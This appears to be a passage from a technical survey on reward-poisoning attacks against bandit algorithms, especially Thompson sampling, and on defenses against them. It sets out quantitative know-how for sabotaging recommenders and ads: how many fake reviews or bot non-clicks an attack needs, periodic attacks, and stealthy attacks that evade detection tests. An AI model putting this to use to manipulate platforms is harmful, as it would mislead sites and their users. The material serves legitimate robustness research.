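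The more general theorem of Zeng, He and colleagues, which covers UCB and ε-greedy as well, also has a condition that is too strict for clicks. With two articles and δ = 0.05, it requires the lowest reward to be 4.7 below the target's mean.

The lemma behind the general theorem does cover clicks, because it depends on how many records the target has. For an article with a click rate of 0.4, it starts to apply after about 200 genuine showings. Its estimate of the fake records needed is conservative, though. If A and B both have 1,000 genuine showings, the lemma requires nearly three fake records for every genuine one that A has or will still receive, whereas the earlier comparison of averages required only about one for every two. An attack on a click-based site therefore needs far fewer fake records in practice than the guarantee suggests, but the evidence that it would succeed comes more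 from calculations and simulations than from the main theorems.

### Small batches of fake reviews

Many bad reviews arriving at once may attract attention, so Zeng, He and colleagues also designed a periodic attack. It adds at most f fake records per arm at a time, then waits a number of rounds calculated so that the learner will not return to the arm before the next batch arrives. Because no genuine records of the arm come in during the attack, it uses the same total number of fakes as adding them all at once.

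This plan works only if the first batch pushes the arm well below the target. On the news site, ten fake non-clicks can bring A's average below 0.4 only if A has fewer than 20 genuine showings. Even if A had 6 clicks from 10 showings, it would have about a one-in-three chance of winning each draw after such a batch. If A is already popular and a thousand readers see it between batches, its average barely moves. So a strict limit on the number of fake records would protect a popular article much better than a new one.

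But a news site publishes new articles every day, and each starts with no click history. A competitor who can send fake clicks in the first few minutes doesn't have to overcome months of genuine ones.

### What the experiments show

The experiments on UCB used ratings of ten films from the MovieLens collection, converted to yes/no rewards. The attack's goal was to make the learner recommend the least popular of the ten. The periodic attack, with batches of at most ten, and the version without a batch limit both reached the 99.68% reported earlier.

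The Thompson sampling experiment used artificial rewards. Ten arms had means from 0.9 down to 0.45 and very little noise (σ = 0.05), and the worst arm was the target. After a million rounds, the learner had chosen the target 99.99% of the time, with an average of 17.65 fake records per run. Inserting the same fake records at random times raised the target's share to only 0.01%. An attack that could give each fake reward any value needed nine records, one for each rival arm.

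These suspiciously small numbers follow from the published algorithm. The attack starts when a rival has 14 genuine records, and the lemma then requires the rival's average to fall below about −1.8. If the genuine records are between 0.5 and 0.9, two fake records can pull the average that low only if each is about −18 or lower. No click or star rating is that low. The experiment didn't test the periodic attack properly either, because two records per rival fit easily into a batch of ten.

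With fake rewards of 0, the attacker would need about 140 records for each rival, or about 1,240 in total. That is seventy times as many as in the experiment, but still only 0.12% of a million rounds. The exaggerated fake rewards therefore let the attack succeed with far fewer records than it would need on a real rating scale, but the basic conclusion is the same.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues provide better evidence on Thompson sampling. They successfully promoted *Glitter* using only valid film ratings, which they planted before the learner's first choice. Many sites start a bandit algorithm with historical data to avoid early mistakes, so an attacker may need access only to old records, not to the running system.

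### What manipulators do and what they could do

The Amazon sellers described earlier fit the model of Feng and colleagues because they paid for praise. Zeng, Poon and colleagues report that some sellers also paid reviewers a commission on top of the refund. This is good evidence that sellers like to promote themselves, but it is little evidence about whether they could harm a competitor. The theorem requires that they can't.

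The same methods would work for sabotage. A reviewer who will buy a product and give it five stars in exchange for a refund could buy a competitor's product and give it one star. The seller would then be paying a competitor for the purchase, which makes the attack less attractive but still possible. Praise has another advantage for the seller because shoppers read the reviews and may buy the product however the algorithm ranks it.

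A competitor can lower an arm's rewards more easily in advertising. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that triggers an ad and never clicks on it, which requires no purchase or false account. Unlike a fake review, however, the bot's non-click counts only when the learner shows that ad, so the bot gets fewer chances as the attack succeeds.

Inside an organization, whether the best arm is protected depends on who can change the records. Jun and colleagues mention clinical trials, where someone who falsifies outcomes could direct most patients to one treatment or mislead researchers about whether it works better than the control. Anyone who can edit the trial's database can make the outcomes of a competitor's patients look worse, even though a drug company can't make those patients sicker by offering a discount.

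The table sorts these cases by whether someone could lower the best arm's rewards.

| Setting | Could someone lower the best arm's rewards? | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants improve their own ratings with discounts, and only real customers can rate | Not easily | The regret bound of Feng and colleagues |
| A site pays users to try options, and they rate too generously | No, the bias is upward | The regret bound of Feng and colleagues |
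| Anyone with an account can review any business | Yes, with fake reviews | Fake records for any arm |
| A site chooses ads by their click rates | Yes, with bots that never click | Attacks by a strong attacker |
| Someone can edit the stored clicks or trial outcomes | Yes, directly | Attacks on stored or incoming rewards |

A platform can belong in more than one row. A marketplace that accepts ratings only from buyers may still rank its products by clicks, which a bot can withhold. Protection has to cover every signal that enters the posterior, because Thompson sampling gives a false non-click the same weight whether it came through a protected channel or an unprotected one.

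It is unclear how often these conditions occur in deployed Thompson sampling systems. Feng and colleagues simulated their arms, and both fake-data papers tested simulated learners, even where they used real film ratings. Zeng, He and colleagues' learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing, and their model leaves out user identities and recommendations based on what similar users liked. To find out, companies that use Thompson sampling would have to measure how many fake records get past their existing checks and how much genuine feedback arrives for arms that the algorithm has stopped choosing. A few hundred false records could be enough on an undefended site with two articles, but none of these experiments measured how many a real site would let through.

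## Whether the posterior can be repaired, and at what price

A site that can't keep false rewards out of its records can still change how it interprets them. It can't recover the correct posterior, because many sets of true rewards fit the same falsified record. Suppose the record shows 20 clicks from 99 showings of article A, and someone may have altered up to 40 of those rewards. The true number of clicks could then be anything from 0 to 60.

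Xu, Wang and Singh proposed that the learner assume the top of this range for every arm. This gives an optimistic posterior, shifted upward by the most an attacker with a given budget could have lowered it. They described the method in 2024 and published it as *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2026), which they present as the first work to make Thompson sampling robust to a strong attacker.

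### An allowance for the worst attack

The learner first picks a number C̄, the attack budget it wants to withstand. It then runs the normal form of Thompson sampling with one change, which is to add C̄ to each arm's total reward. An arm with k pulls therefore gets a posterior with

mean = (sum of the arm's observed rewards + C̄)/(k+1), variance = 1/(k+1).

With C̄ = 40, article A's posterior mean rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Every arm gets the same C̄, because the learner doesn't observe which arm an attacker chose.

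The repair changes only the prior mean, which it sets to C̄ for every arm. An attack that removes a total of C from an arm's rewards acts like a prior mean of −C. If the attacker removes exactly C̄, the two cancel, and the arm has the posterior that its uncorrupted rewards would have produced. If the attacker removes less, the arm's posterior mean is too high.

As long as the attacker's budget is at most C̄, the attack therefore never makes the best arm look worse than its honest rewards would. The best arm's posterior draws are at least as likely to exceed any threshold as they would be without an attack. This restores the step of Agrawal and Goyal's proof that false zeros invalidate. Unusually low honest rewards can still keep the best arm from being played for a while, but no more often than they would without an attack.

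The inferior arms also get the bonus, and for them it works like the false praise described earlier. An arm with k pulls has a bonus of C̄/(k+1), and an attacker may have added up to C/(k+1) on top. Both shrink as the learner pulls the arm. In the proof, an inferior arm counts as settled after 12C/Δ or 32 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² pulls, whichever is larger. By then the bonus is at most a twelfth of the gap, and a lucky draw would have to cover another quarter of the gap before the arm could trouble the best one. (One printed inequality leaves out the bonus, but these constants are large enough for the result to hold.)

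Xu, Wang and Singh expect the idea to work with other priors, though they developed it only for normal ones. For clicks, the natural equivalent would be to count up to C̄ of an arm's recorded failures as successes. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, six false zeros cut the best arm's chance of being pulled to 1 in 78,125. A learner that allowed for six false zeros would give that arm the posterior Beta(7, 1) and pull it 79% of the time.

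### The regret bound and its constant

For N arms and any attack with a budget of at most C̄, Xu, Wang and Singh proved that the expected regret is

O(√(NT ln N) + N·C̄ + N).

The first term is the bound for the normal form without an attack. The second is the regret added by the allowance. It matches the earlier estimate for false praise, where a bonus of C̄ lasts for about C̄/Δ pulls of an inferior arm and adds about C̄ to the regret.

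A learner that knows the attacker's budget can set C̄ = C, and no algorithm can then do much better. Wang, Zuo and colleagues proved that a strong attacker can force a regret of order NC on any algorithm. For example, one of N arms might always give a reward of 0.5 while the rest give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0, and a budget of C allows 2C such changes. Until the budget runs out, all arms look identical. To have an even chance of finding the good one, the learner has to pull about half the arms 2C times each. That takes about NC rounds, and the learner loses 0.5 in nearly all of them.

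When the attack budget is unknown, Xu, Wang and Singh set C̄ = √(T ln N/N). N·C̄ then equals √(NT ln N), so the allowance adds no more than the first term of the regret bound. The bound stays at order √(NT ln N) for attacks up to C̄, which is about 567 with five arms and a million rounds, but the theorem gives no guarantee for larger attacks.

The theorem describes only how regret grows. Its proof contains the constant 72(e⁶⁴ + 4), about 4.5 × 10²⁹, so the bound on regret is larger than the number of rounds any website could run. Only experiments or direct estimates can therefore show whether the method is useful in practice. The repair didn't introduce this constant, which comes from Agrawal and Goyal's analysis of the algorithm without an attacker.

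### What the learner pays when nobody attacks

The lower bound of He and colleagues implies that any learner, including the repaired one, can withstand larger attacks only by accepting more regret when nobody attacks. The setting for an unknown budget gives up the logarithmic regret of standard Thompson sampling, because C̄ grows like √T and each inferior arm adds about C̄ to the regret. With five arms and 5,000 rounds, C̄ is about 40. If each inferior arm has a gap of 0.1, the bonus alone can require up to about 400 pulls of each. The four inferior arms together could then take up to 1,600 pulls, nearly a third of the run, and add up to 160 to the regret. The random spread of the draws adds further pulls, so with gaps this small a 5,000-round run would probably end before the learner had settled on the best arm.

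Longer runs give the bonus time to fade. The table below estimates what happens on the news site over a million visitors, with click rates of 0.6 for article A and 0.4 for article B. The middle column counts the clicks that the site loses without an attack. The last counts the clicks on A that an attacker must cancel to drive A out. (The calculation assumes that an arm drops out once the learner would need a draw several standard deviations above that arm's posterior mean, as in the earlier estimates.)

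| C̄ | Regret without an attack | Clicks an attacker must cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard Thompson sampling) | 106 | 104 |
| 10 | 125 | 132 |
| 100 | 269 | 337 |
| 589 (setting for an unknown budget) | 897 | 1,242 |

The two columns rise together, much as the lower bound suggests. Making the attack require twelve times as much corruption makes the site's own regret more than eight times as large. In each repaired row, the attacker needs more than C̄ because cancelling a click can remove at most 1 and A keeps earning clicks during the attack.

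The site incurs most of this extra regret whether or not anyone attacks. An attacker who stays within C̄ and cancels clicks on A only uses up A's bonus, while B has to lose its own bonus through pulls in either case. For a trillion visitors, the setting for an unknown budget would raise the regret from about 240 clicks to about 600,000. That is still a tiny share of the visitors, and a site that fears sabotage might gladly accept it, but a site that has never been attacked would be giving up many clicks for protection it may not need.

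Widening the posteriors is another way to keep the learner sampling a suppressed arm. *Adaptive Variance Inflation in Thompson Sampling* multiplies the sampling variance in the normal form by a factor that depends on the round and the arm. The method keeps worst-case optimal regret and copes with misspecified models, but it isn't designed to stop an attacker. As a defense against a known budget, widening seems to add too much regret for the protection it gives. Suppose an attacker can lower one reward by 25 in a run of a million rounds. If the learner widened all posteriors by the same factor, it would need standard deviations nearly five times as large. For a gap of 0.2, this would raise the regret without an attack from about 106 to about 2,400. Setting C̄ = 25 instead would raise it to about 150.

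### The repair in simulation

Xu, Wang and Singh tested the method in 2024 on five arms over 5,000 rounds, repeating each experiment ten times. They used two attacks from Jun and colleagues, the oracle attack and one that estimates the means as it runs. With an attack budget of 25, the regret of UCB and standard Thompson sampling kept rising throughout the run, which means they rarely pulled the best arm. The repaired learner's regret rose quickly at first and then more slowly, whether it was given the budget or used the setting for an unknown one.

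They then varied the budget. When the learner was given the budget, regret grew almost linearly with it, consistent with the theorem. When the learner wasn't given the budget, regret stayed moderate up to a threshold and then rose rapidly. The guarantee for these runs holds up to a budget of about 40, so the budget of 25 was well within it.

These results support the theorem in cases where its constant makes the bound useless, but they are a mild test of the method. Jun and colleagues designed their attacks before the repair existed, and neither attack exploits the bonus. An attacker who knew about it might inflate an inferior arm's rewards instead of lowering the best arm's, since the inflation would add to a bonus that is already too large. The damage should be limited. With C̄ = 25, the four bonuses add about 100 to the regret in total, and inflating rewards with the same budget would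 add roughly another 25. For unrelated arms, Xu, Wang and Singh compared their method only with UCB and standard Thompson sampling, so the experiment doesn't show whether it beats other robust algorithms.

### Defending without knowing the budget

A fixed C̄ protects the learner up to one attack budget and can fail badly above it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tried to make this failure less abrupt by dividing the run of the elimination method described earlier into phases, each twice as long as the one before. The algorithm allows for smaller and smaller attacks in the later phases. If it wrongly discards the best arm in one of these phases, the remaining arms still include one nearly as good, so the error adds little regret per round.

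Leaving out logarithms, the regret is of order √(KT) + KC² for K arms. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also showed why C is squared. Suppose an algorithm has a regret bound of the form T^α + C^β. Without an attack its regret is of order T^α, so a budget of that order is enough to make the regret linear. For the bound to allow linear regret, (T^α)^β must be at least of order T, so β must be at least 1/α, which is 2 for an algorithm with √T regret. The same reasoning rules out any bound that adds a power of log T to a power of C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar achieved such a bound against weak attackers, but their algorithm relies on random choices that a strong attacker can see.

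The simpler method of Xu, Wang and Singh fits the same pattern. Its regret bound doesn't depend on C below the threshold. Above it, NC² exceeds T ln N, which is more than the learner can lose. A single well-chosen allowance therefore does as well as the phases in terms of growth rates.

Zuo dropped the goal of low regret and asked what share of the best possible reward a learner can secure against a strong attacker. The first of two algorithms favors the arm with the highest average but pulls each of the others with a constant probability ρ = ε/K, so the attacker can't shut off the honest rewards, as with ε-greedy. For any attack budget that grows more slowly than T, the algorithm collects at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible reward, minus a term that also grows more slowly than T.

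Zuo tried this on two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and turned every success of the better arm into a failure until the budget ran out. More exploration found the better arm sooner but lost more reward afterwards. By a rough calculation, the budget lasts for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm, and about 1,333 unpoisoned pulls must follow before its average exceeds 0.2. With ρ = 0.1, these 3,333 pulls take about 33,000 rounds, and the learner collects about 78% of the best possible reward over the whole run. With ρ = 0.05, they take about 67,000 rounds and the share is 61%. With ρ = 0.02, the run ends before the learner recovers. Standard Thompson sampling would get about 40%, because the attacker could make it abandon the better arm early with well under a third of the budget.

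Zuo's second algorithm pulls each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with its average reward, so it explores worse-looking arms less. For two arms and ε = 0.1, an arm with an average of zero still gets about one pull in 400. Neither of the two algorithms ever stops exploring, so both keep losing a fixed share of the reward, while the repaired Thompson sampling loses a share that shrinks as the run gets longer. But they need no estimate of the attacker's budget, and they eventually recover from attacks far above the √T threshold.

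### Checking some of the rewards

All these methods use only records that the attacker may have falsified. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022), the learner can check the true reward in a limited number of rounds, through a secure channel or an audit. This removes the trade-off between robustness and regret, at least for fixed gaps. On the order of log T checks are enough to restore regret of order log T, even if the attacker can falsify every unchecked reward.

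The simplest version has two stages. The learner first compares the arms using only verified rewards, until the chance of picking the wrong one is at most 1/T. It then pulls the winner for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so later poisoning can't affect its choices. If the news site's editors knew that the gap between A and B was 0.2, about 345 verified showings of each article would be enough for a million visitors. The comparison would lose the site about 69 clicks. A second version builds verification into UCB and mixes exploring with exploiting, which avoids the small risk that the first stage never ends.

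Rangi and colleagues also proved that if the number of checks grows more slowly than log T by a power of log T, an attacker can make the regret grow faster than logarithmically. The bounds are worse when the gaps may be tiny. With at most B checks and an attacker with an unlimited budget, the regret on the hardest problems is at least of order T√(K/B), and the sum of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3). When the attacker's budget C is also limited, another of their algorithms achieves a regret of order min{C, T/√B}, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, but only against weak attackers. For strong attackers, they only sketch a similar result, which requires the learner to know C.

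Verification works best against someone who tampers with records between the visitor and the learner. A news site could, for example, compare a sample of stored clicks with signed logs from readers' browsers. This would not catch the bot that triggers an ad and never clicks on it, because the non-click really happened and the logs would match. To catch the bot, the site would have to check whether the visitor was a person, which is a separate and harder problem. A fake review from a real account would also pass this kind of audit, because the account really posted it.

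None of the methods from Rangi and colleagues uses Thompson sampling. A version of Thompson sampling that computed posteriors from verified rewards alone would be safe from false records, but it would need a rule for when to stop verifying the best arm, because it pulls that arm almost every round.

### Looking for a sudden change

An attack that starts late makes the arm's observed rewards drop. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, use this drop to detect attacks with a test that runs alongside the bandit algorithm. After each pull of an arm, the learner puts an interval around the arm's running average, with the error margin β(n) that Liu and Shroff's attacker used as its width. The learner raises an alarm when an arm's intervals no longer have any point in common. With unaltered rewards, all the intervals contain the true mean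 with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

The test barely reduces performance when nobody attacks, which makes it attractive compared with the other defenses. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms and a noise level of 0.1, it detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability. But Wang, Wang and Wang also designed an attack that evades the test. The attack lowers each arm's rewards by a steady amount from the start, so the running averages stay consistent with one another.

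Whether this attack can work against UCB or ε-greedy depends on the first arm's first reward. If that reward is more than β(1) above the target arm's mean, an attacker can't bring the first arm's average below the target's without setting off the alarm. With ten arms, a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.36. An attacker who doesn't yet know the target's mean has no sure way to choose a low enough first reward.

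For clicks, the test offers much less protection. The noise level can be as high as 0.5, and β(1) is about 1.6 even with two articles. No reward can exceed a click rate by more than 1, so the favorable case never arises. The test also misses a simple attack. If the attacker cancels every click on article A from its first showing, A's record is all zeros, which is as steady as a record can be, so the six false zeros in the earlier example would go undetected.

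Even an attack that starts late can succeed before the test detects it. Suppose A has 60 honest clicks from 99 showings, B is well established at 0.4, and the attacker then cancels all later clicks on A. With δ = 0.05, the test needs about 230 false zeros before the intervals separate. By that point, standard Thompson sampling shows A to only about one visitor in 30,000. Collecting that many zeros takes more than 400,000 visitors, because the test depends on showings of A and the attack makes them rare. An attacker who stopped at 200 zeros would never trigger the test.

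Wang, Wang and Wang proved their limits on stealthy attacks for UCB, ε-greedy and a general class of algorithms that make little use of randomness. Thompson sampling falls outside that class. They also constructed randomized algorithms with low regret against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, so low regret by itself doesn't guarantee that the test helps. They did not study what the learner should do after an alarm. It could restart its estimates, but then an attacker might trigger alarms to make it discard good data.

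### Outliers, random errors and learned defenses

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) assumes that an attacker can change a limited number of observations, but by any amount. It replaces the usual posterior with one that is less sensitive to outliers, and chooses options with a UCB rule. Two versions of the method keep regret sublinear over T rounds with up to order T^(1/4) and T^(1/7) corrupted observations respectively, or about 32 and 7 for a million rounds if we ignore constants. Without outliers, the regret bounds match those of the standard algorithm. The method would suit defence against a single enormous false report, which is the easiest attack on Gaussian Thompson sampling. It is less suited to clicks, where a false zero looks like any other zero.

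*CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2024) considers unrelated arms when arbitrary values replace a fixed fraction of the rewards. This describes faulty sensors or careless data entry better than an attacker who waits for the best arm. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) extends a version of EXP3 to corrupted rewards. It aims for valid statistical conclusions from the records as well as a regret bound. This matters in a clinical trial, where doctors want to know how well each treatment works as well as which one to give next.

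The most recent approach trains a learner on attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) starts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network has been trained on many example problems to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. If it predicts perfectly, it outputs the probability that each arm is best given the record, and picking arms with those probabilities is Thompson sampling. The network shares Thompson sampling's weakness, because a false record leads to false probabilities even though the network itself doesn't change.

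The defense is a further round of training on poisoned records:

1. Set up many bandit problems, each with its own attacker.
2. Let the network play while the attackers corrupt a fixed fraction of the rewards, each adding an amount that depends on the arm.
3. Adjust each attacker so that the network earns less true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget.
4. Train the network to name the truly best arm from the corrupted record, and repeat.

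In bandit problems with trained attackers, the resulting network clearly outperformed both standard algorithms and versions of UCB designed for corrupted rewards. It also remained robust against attackers that adapted to its past choices.

Xu, Wang and Singh's learner assumes the worst about every arm's losses, whatever the attacker does. The trained network instead learns which records attackers tend to produce, and so approximates a posterior that includes the attacker in its model. This can be much less wasteful, since the network doesn't have to give every arm the full bonus. But the approach depends on the training attackers resembling the real one, and Sasnauskas and colleagues support it with experiments rather than a regret bound that holds for every attack.

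## The same bias when arms share features

The learners so far have treated every article as unrelated to the others. A site that publishes hundreds of articles a day can't learn about each one from scratch, but it can describe each article by a few numbers, such as its length, topic and how well it matches the visitor, and learn how much each number matters.

In a linear contextual bandit, each arm has a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. Its mean reward is x·μ, the sum of each feature times the matching entry of μ. All arms share the vector μ, which is unknown to the learner. The feature vectors may change from one visitor to the next.

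### Linear Thompson sampling

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, adapted the algorithm to this setting and gave the first regret bound for it. The learner keeps a d-by-d matrix B, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector f, which starts at zero. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the estimate μ̂ = B⁻¹f. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the estimate slightly toward zero.
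2. Draw one vector μ̃ from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and covariance v²B⁻¹.
3. Pull the arm with the highest predicted reward x·μ̃.
4. Add xxᵀ to B and rx to f, where x is the pulled arm's feature vector and r is the observed reward.

The learner's uncertainty about an arm is u(x) = √(xᵀB⁻¹x), and the arm's predicted reward varies between draws with a standard deviation of v·u(x). If each arm has a single feature that no other arm shares, an arm with k pulls has an uncertainty of 1/√(k+1). With v = 1, this is the Gaussian version of Thompson sampling used in earlier sections.

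The proof requires a larger v, equal to R√(9d ln(T/δ)), where R is the noise level and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For two unrelated articles, click rewards, a million visitors and δ = 0.05, v is about 8.7. Compared with v = 1, an attacker would need about 76 times as many false zeros to make the site rule out an article, but the site would also show the worse article about 76 times as often before ruling it out.

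With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order d√(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if an adversary picks the feature vectors each round after seeing the whole history. But the adversary can't choose the rewards freely, because their means must equal x·μ.

### One false reward, many wrong predictions

If an attacker adds cₛ to the reward in round s, the vector f changes by cₛxₛ. The prediction for any arm x, whether or not the learner has ever pulled it, then shifts by

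Σₛ cₛ xᵀB⁻¹xₛ.

Suppose the site scores articles on two features, politics and sport. A politics article with features (1, 0) has 60 clicks from 99 showings, and a sports article with features (0, 1) has 40 from 99. The site now publishes an article on the politics of sport, with features (0.8, 0.6). Its predicted click rate is 0.72, and with v = 1 the learner would show it to about 97% of the first visitors.

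If an attacker had cancelled all 60 clicks on the politics article, the falsified rewards would also affect the new article, because the articles share features. The new article's prediction would be 0.24, and the learner would show it to only about 4% of visitors, even though nobody had seen it or falsified a reward for it. If the arms were unrelated, it would start with a posterior of mean 0 and variance 1, and its draws would beat a well-known rival at 0.4 about a third of the time.

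The total bias has a simple bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, xᵀB⁻¹xₛ is at most u(x)·u(xₛ) in size. If no feature vector is longer than 1, u(xₛ) is at most 1, so

bias in the prediction for x ≤ u(x) · Σₛ |cₛ| u(xₛ) ≤ C · u(x).

The factor u(xₛ) measures how much influence a false reward has. It is close to 1 when the learner has hardly seen that combination of features, and falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 showings because honest data dilute the false reward. This dilution was the reason to attack early when arms were unrelated. With shared features, an attacker who arrives late gets another chance whenever the site publishes an item with an unusual combination of features.

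He et al. trace the weakness of some earlier robust algorithms to this bound. A learner that simply allows for a bias of C·u(x) has a regret bound with a term of order dC√T, which makes the regret bound useless once C reaches about √T.

### Giving unusual observations less weight

He and colleagues' remedy was to give less weight to observations in poorly known directions. They used it in CW-OFUL, a UCB-style algorithm for linear bandits. Xu, Wang and Singh applied the same weights to linear Thompson sampling, instead of the optimistic posterior they use for unrelated arms. Each observation gets the weight

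w = min(1, γ/u(x)),

and in step 4 the learner adds w·xxᵀ to B and w·rx to f. The weight depends on the features and the earlier pulls but not on the reward, so a false reward can't increase its own weight.

In the bias bound, each |cₛ|u(xₛ) becomes |cₛ|wₛu(xₛ). In round s, wₛu(xₛ) was at most γ, and the uncertainty about xₛ can only shrink afterwards, so the sum is at most Cγ. The bias is therefore at most Cγ·u(x).

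A learner that knows the attacker's budget C sets γ = √d/C, which limits the bias to √d·u(x) however large C is. The standard deviation of the draws, v·u(x), also contains a factor of √d, so the attacker can push a prediction down by only a limited number of standard deviations.

With d = 5 and C = 200, γ is about 0.011. Suppose the attacker uses the whole budget to corrupt the first reward from an arm whose feature vector has length 1, which was the attack that needed the least corruption when arms were unrelated.

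| | Fall in the arm's prediction | Uncertainty u(x) afterwards | Fall divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 100 | 0.71 | 141 |
| With weights | 2.2 | 0.99 | 2.2 |

Weighting slows learning. After 1,000 showings of the same feature vector, the weighted learner has only as much information as about 42 ordinary observations would give. Its uncertainty is 0.15, compared with 0.03 without weights. This wider posterior makes the learner keep trying arms that look bad, whereas the optimistic posterior shifts the mean without changing the width.

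This repairs the step of the regret proof that false rewards break. The proof needs the best arm's draw to exceed its true mean reasonably often, and Xu, Wang and Singh show that the probability is at least

1/(4√π · e^((1 + Cγ/√d)²)).

This probability is about 1 in 19 without an attack. With γ = √d/C, it is about 1 in 390, whatever the budget. Setting γ = 1 turns the weights off. For d = 5 and C = 200, this raises the exponent above 8,000, which makes the guarantee worthless.

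### The regret bound

With a known budget, Xu, Wang and Singh prove that the regret is, with high probability, at most

Õ(d√(dT) + d√d·C),

where Õ means that the bound leaves out logarithms. The first term is the regret of linear Thompson sampling without an attack. The second comes from the rounds in which the weight is below 1. In those rounds u(x) equals w·u(x)²/γ, and the sum of w·u(x)² over the run is at most 2d ln(1+T). The uncertainties therefore add up to at most 2√d·C·ln(1+T). The regret is at most this total times a factor of order d.

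CW-OFUL has a bound of Õ(d√T + dC), which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still gives as the optimal rate. Both terms are smaller by a factor of √d than those for the repaired Thompson sampling. Xu, Wang and Singh cite a proof that linear Thompson sampling can't do better than d√(dT) in the worst case even with uncorrupted rewards, so the repair doesn't cause the difference in the first term.

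If the budget is unknown, the paper sets γ = √(d/T). The regret then stays at Õ(d√(dT)) for any budget up to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Above that, the paper uses the trivial bound, which is of order T (misprinted as √T). The general bound contains the factor e^((1 + C/√T)²), which is about 55 at a budget of √T and about 8,100 at twice that.

### How the weighted learner performed

Xu, Wang and Singh simulated five arms with five features over 5,000 rounds, with an attack budget of 200, or 0.04 per round on average. The regret of standard linear Thompson sampling and LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, rose quickly throughout the run. The weighted learner's regret levelled off after some early exploration, even when it wasn't given the budget. In that case the theorem covers budgets only up to about 71, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

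As the budget varied, regret followed the same pattern as with unrelated arms. The weighted learner did slightly worse than CW-OFUL when the budget was known and much better when it was unknown, especially when the attack was large. This is encouraging because the bounds would favor CW-OFUL.

As with unrelated arms, the bound is too loose to be of much use for runs of this length, because the factor of 55 alone makes it larger than the most any learner could lose. Again, neither of the two simulated attacks exploits the repair.

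### Attacks on linear Thompson sampling

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) introduced both attacks. Its setting differs in that all arms share the visitor's feature vector, but each arm has its own unknown parameter vector. A false reward for one article therefore biases the predictions for that article across many visitors, but doesn't affect the other articles.

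Their simpler attack replaces every reward from a non-target arm with random noise around 0. Because they assume that all true mean rewards are positive, the target then looks best for every visitor, and the general argument against low-regret learners applies.

In a second attack, the attacker estimates how much to subtract from each reward, up to 1. Garcelon and colleagues tried both attacks on linear Thompson sampling for a million rounds, with artificial data and with ratings of jokes (Jester) and films (MovieLens). The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner chose the target.

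| Attack | Artificial data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Noise around 0 | 97.8% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| Estimated reduction | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

The second attack probably works better because it subtracts the full 1 while its estimates are still uncertain, which pushes many early rewards below zero. Under the first attack, linear Thompson sampling chose the target less often on all three data sets than LinUCB, ε-greedy and an expert-based relative of EXP3 did, possibly because wide posteriors keep the learner trying other arms for longer.

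Garcelon and colleagues also considered an attacker who falsifies the visitor's features instead of the rewards. The attack exaggerates the features whenever the learner is about to choose a non-target arm, so an ordinary reward looks small for such a visitor. Their proof covers LinUCB but not Thompson sampling, because the attacker has to predict the next pull and Thompson sampling chooses it using random draws. In experiments where 30% of the arms were targets, the attack raised linear Thompson sampling's share of target pulls from 26% to 97% on Jester and from 33% to 99% on MovieLens. The random draws gave real protection only on artificial data, where the share rose from 27% to 31%, while LinUCB's reached 99%.

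In a third scenario, malware on one visitor's device let the attacker falsify only that visitor's features. The attacker wanted linear Thompson sampling to choose the worst arm for this visitor. The algorithm chose that arm 80% of the time on Jester, but only 18% on the artificial data and 6% on MovieLens.

### When shared features get in the attacker's way

Shared features spread both true and false information between arms. The usual attack leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged, and if all arms depend on the same μ, the learner also uses those rewards to estimate the other arms. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, proved that this can make it impossible for an attack to succeed with only small total changes to the rewards.

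Their example has three arms and two features, which we can read as political lean and amount of original reporting. The reward is minutes of reading, and μ = (1, 1). (The feature vectors are longer than 1, but rescaling them changes nothing.)

| Article | Lean | Reporting | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-leaning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Left-leaning | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants the site to show the neutral article. The site learns from that article's honest rewards that one unit of reporting is worth one minute. Both other articles have two units, so each is worth two minutes before accounting for lean. The attacker can make readers seem to dislike a rightward lean, but that makes the left-leaning article look better by the same amount. If the apparent value of lean is a, the two articles have predicted rewards of 2 + a and 2 − a, one of which is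 always at least 2.

Without the left-leaning article, the attack would work. The attacker could set a = −2, and the right-leaning article would seem worth nothing.

Wang, Xu and Wang turned this into an exact condition. For a target with features x̃, a cheap attack on every low-regret learner is possible if and only if some vector θ within the allowed length satisfies

θ·x̃ = μ·x̃ and θ·x < θ·x̃ for every other arm x.

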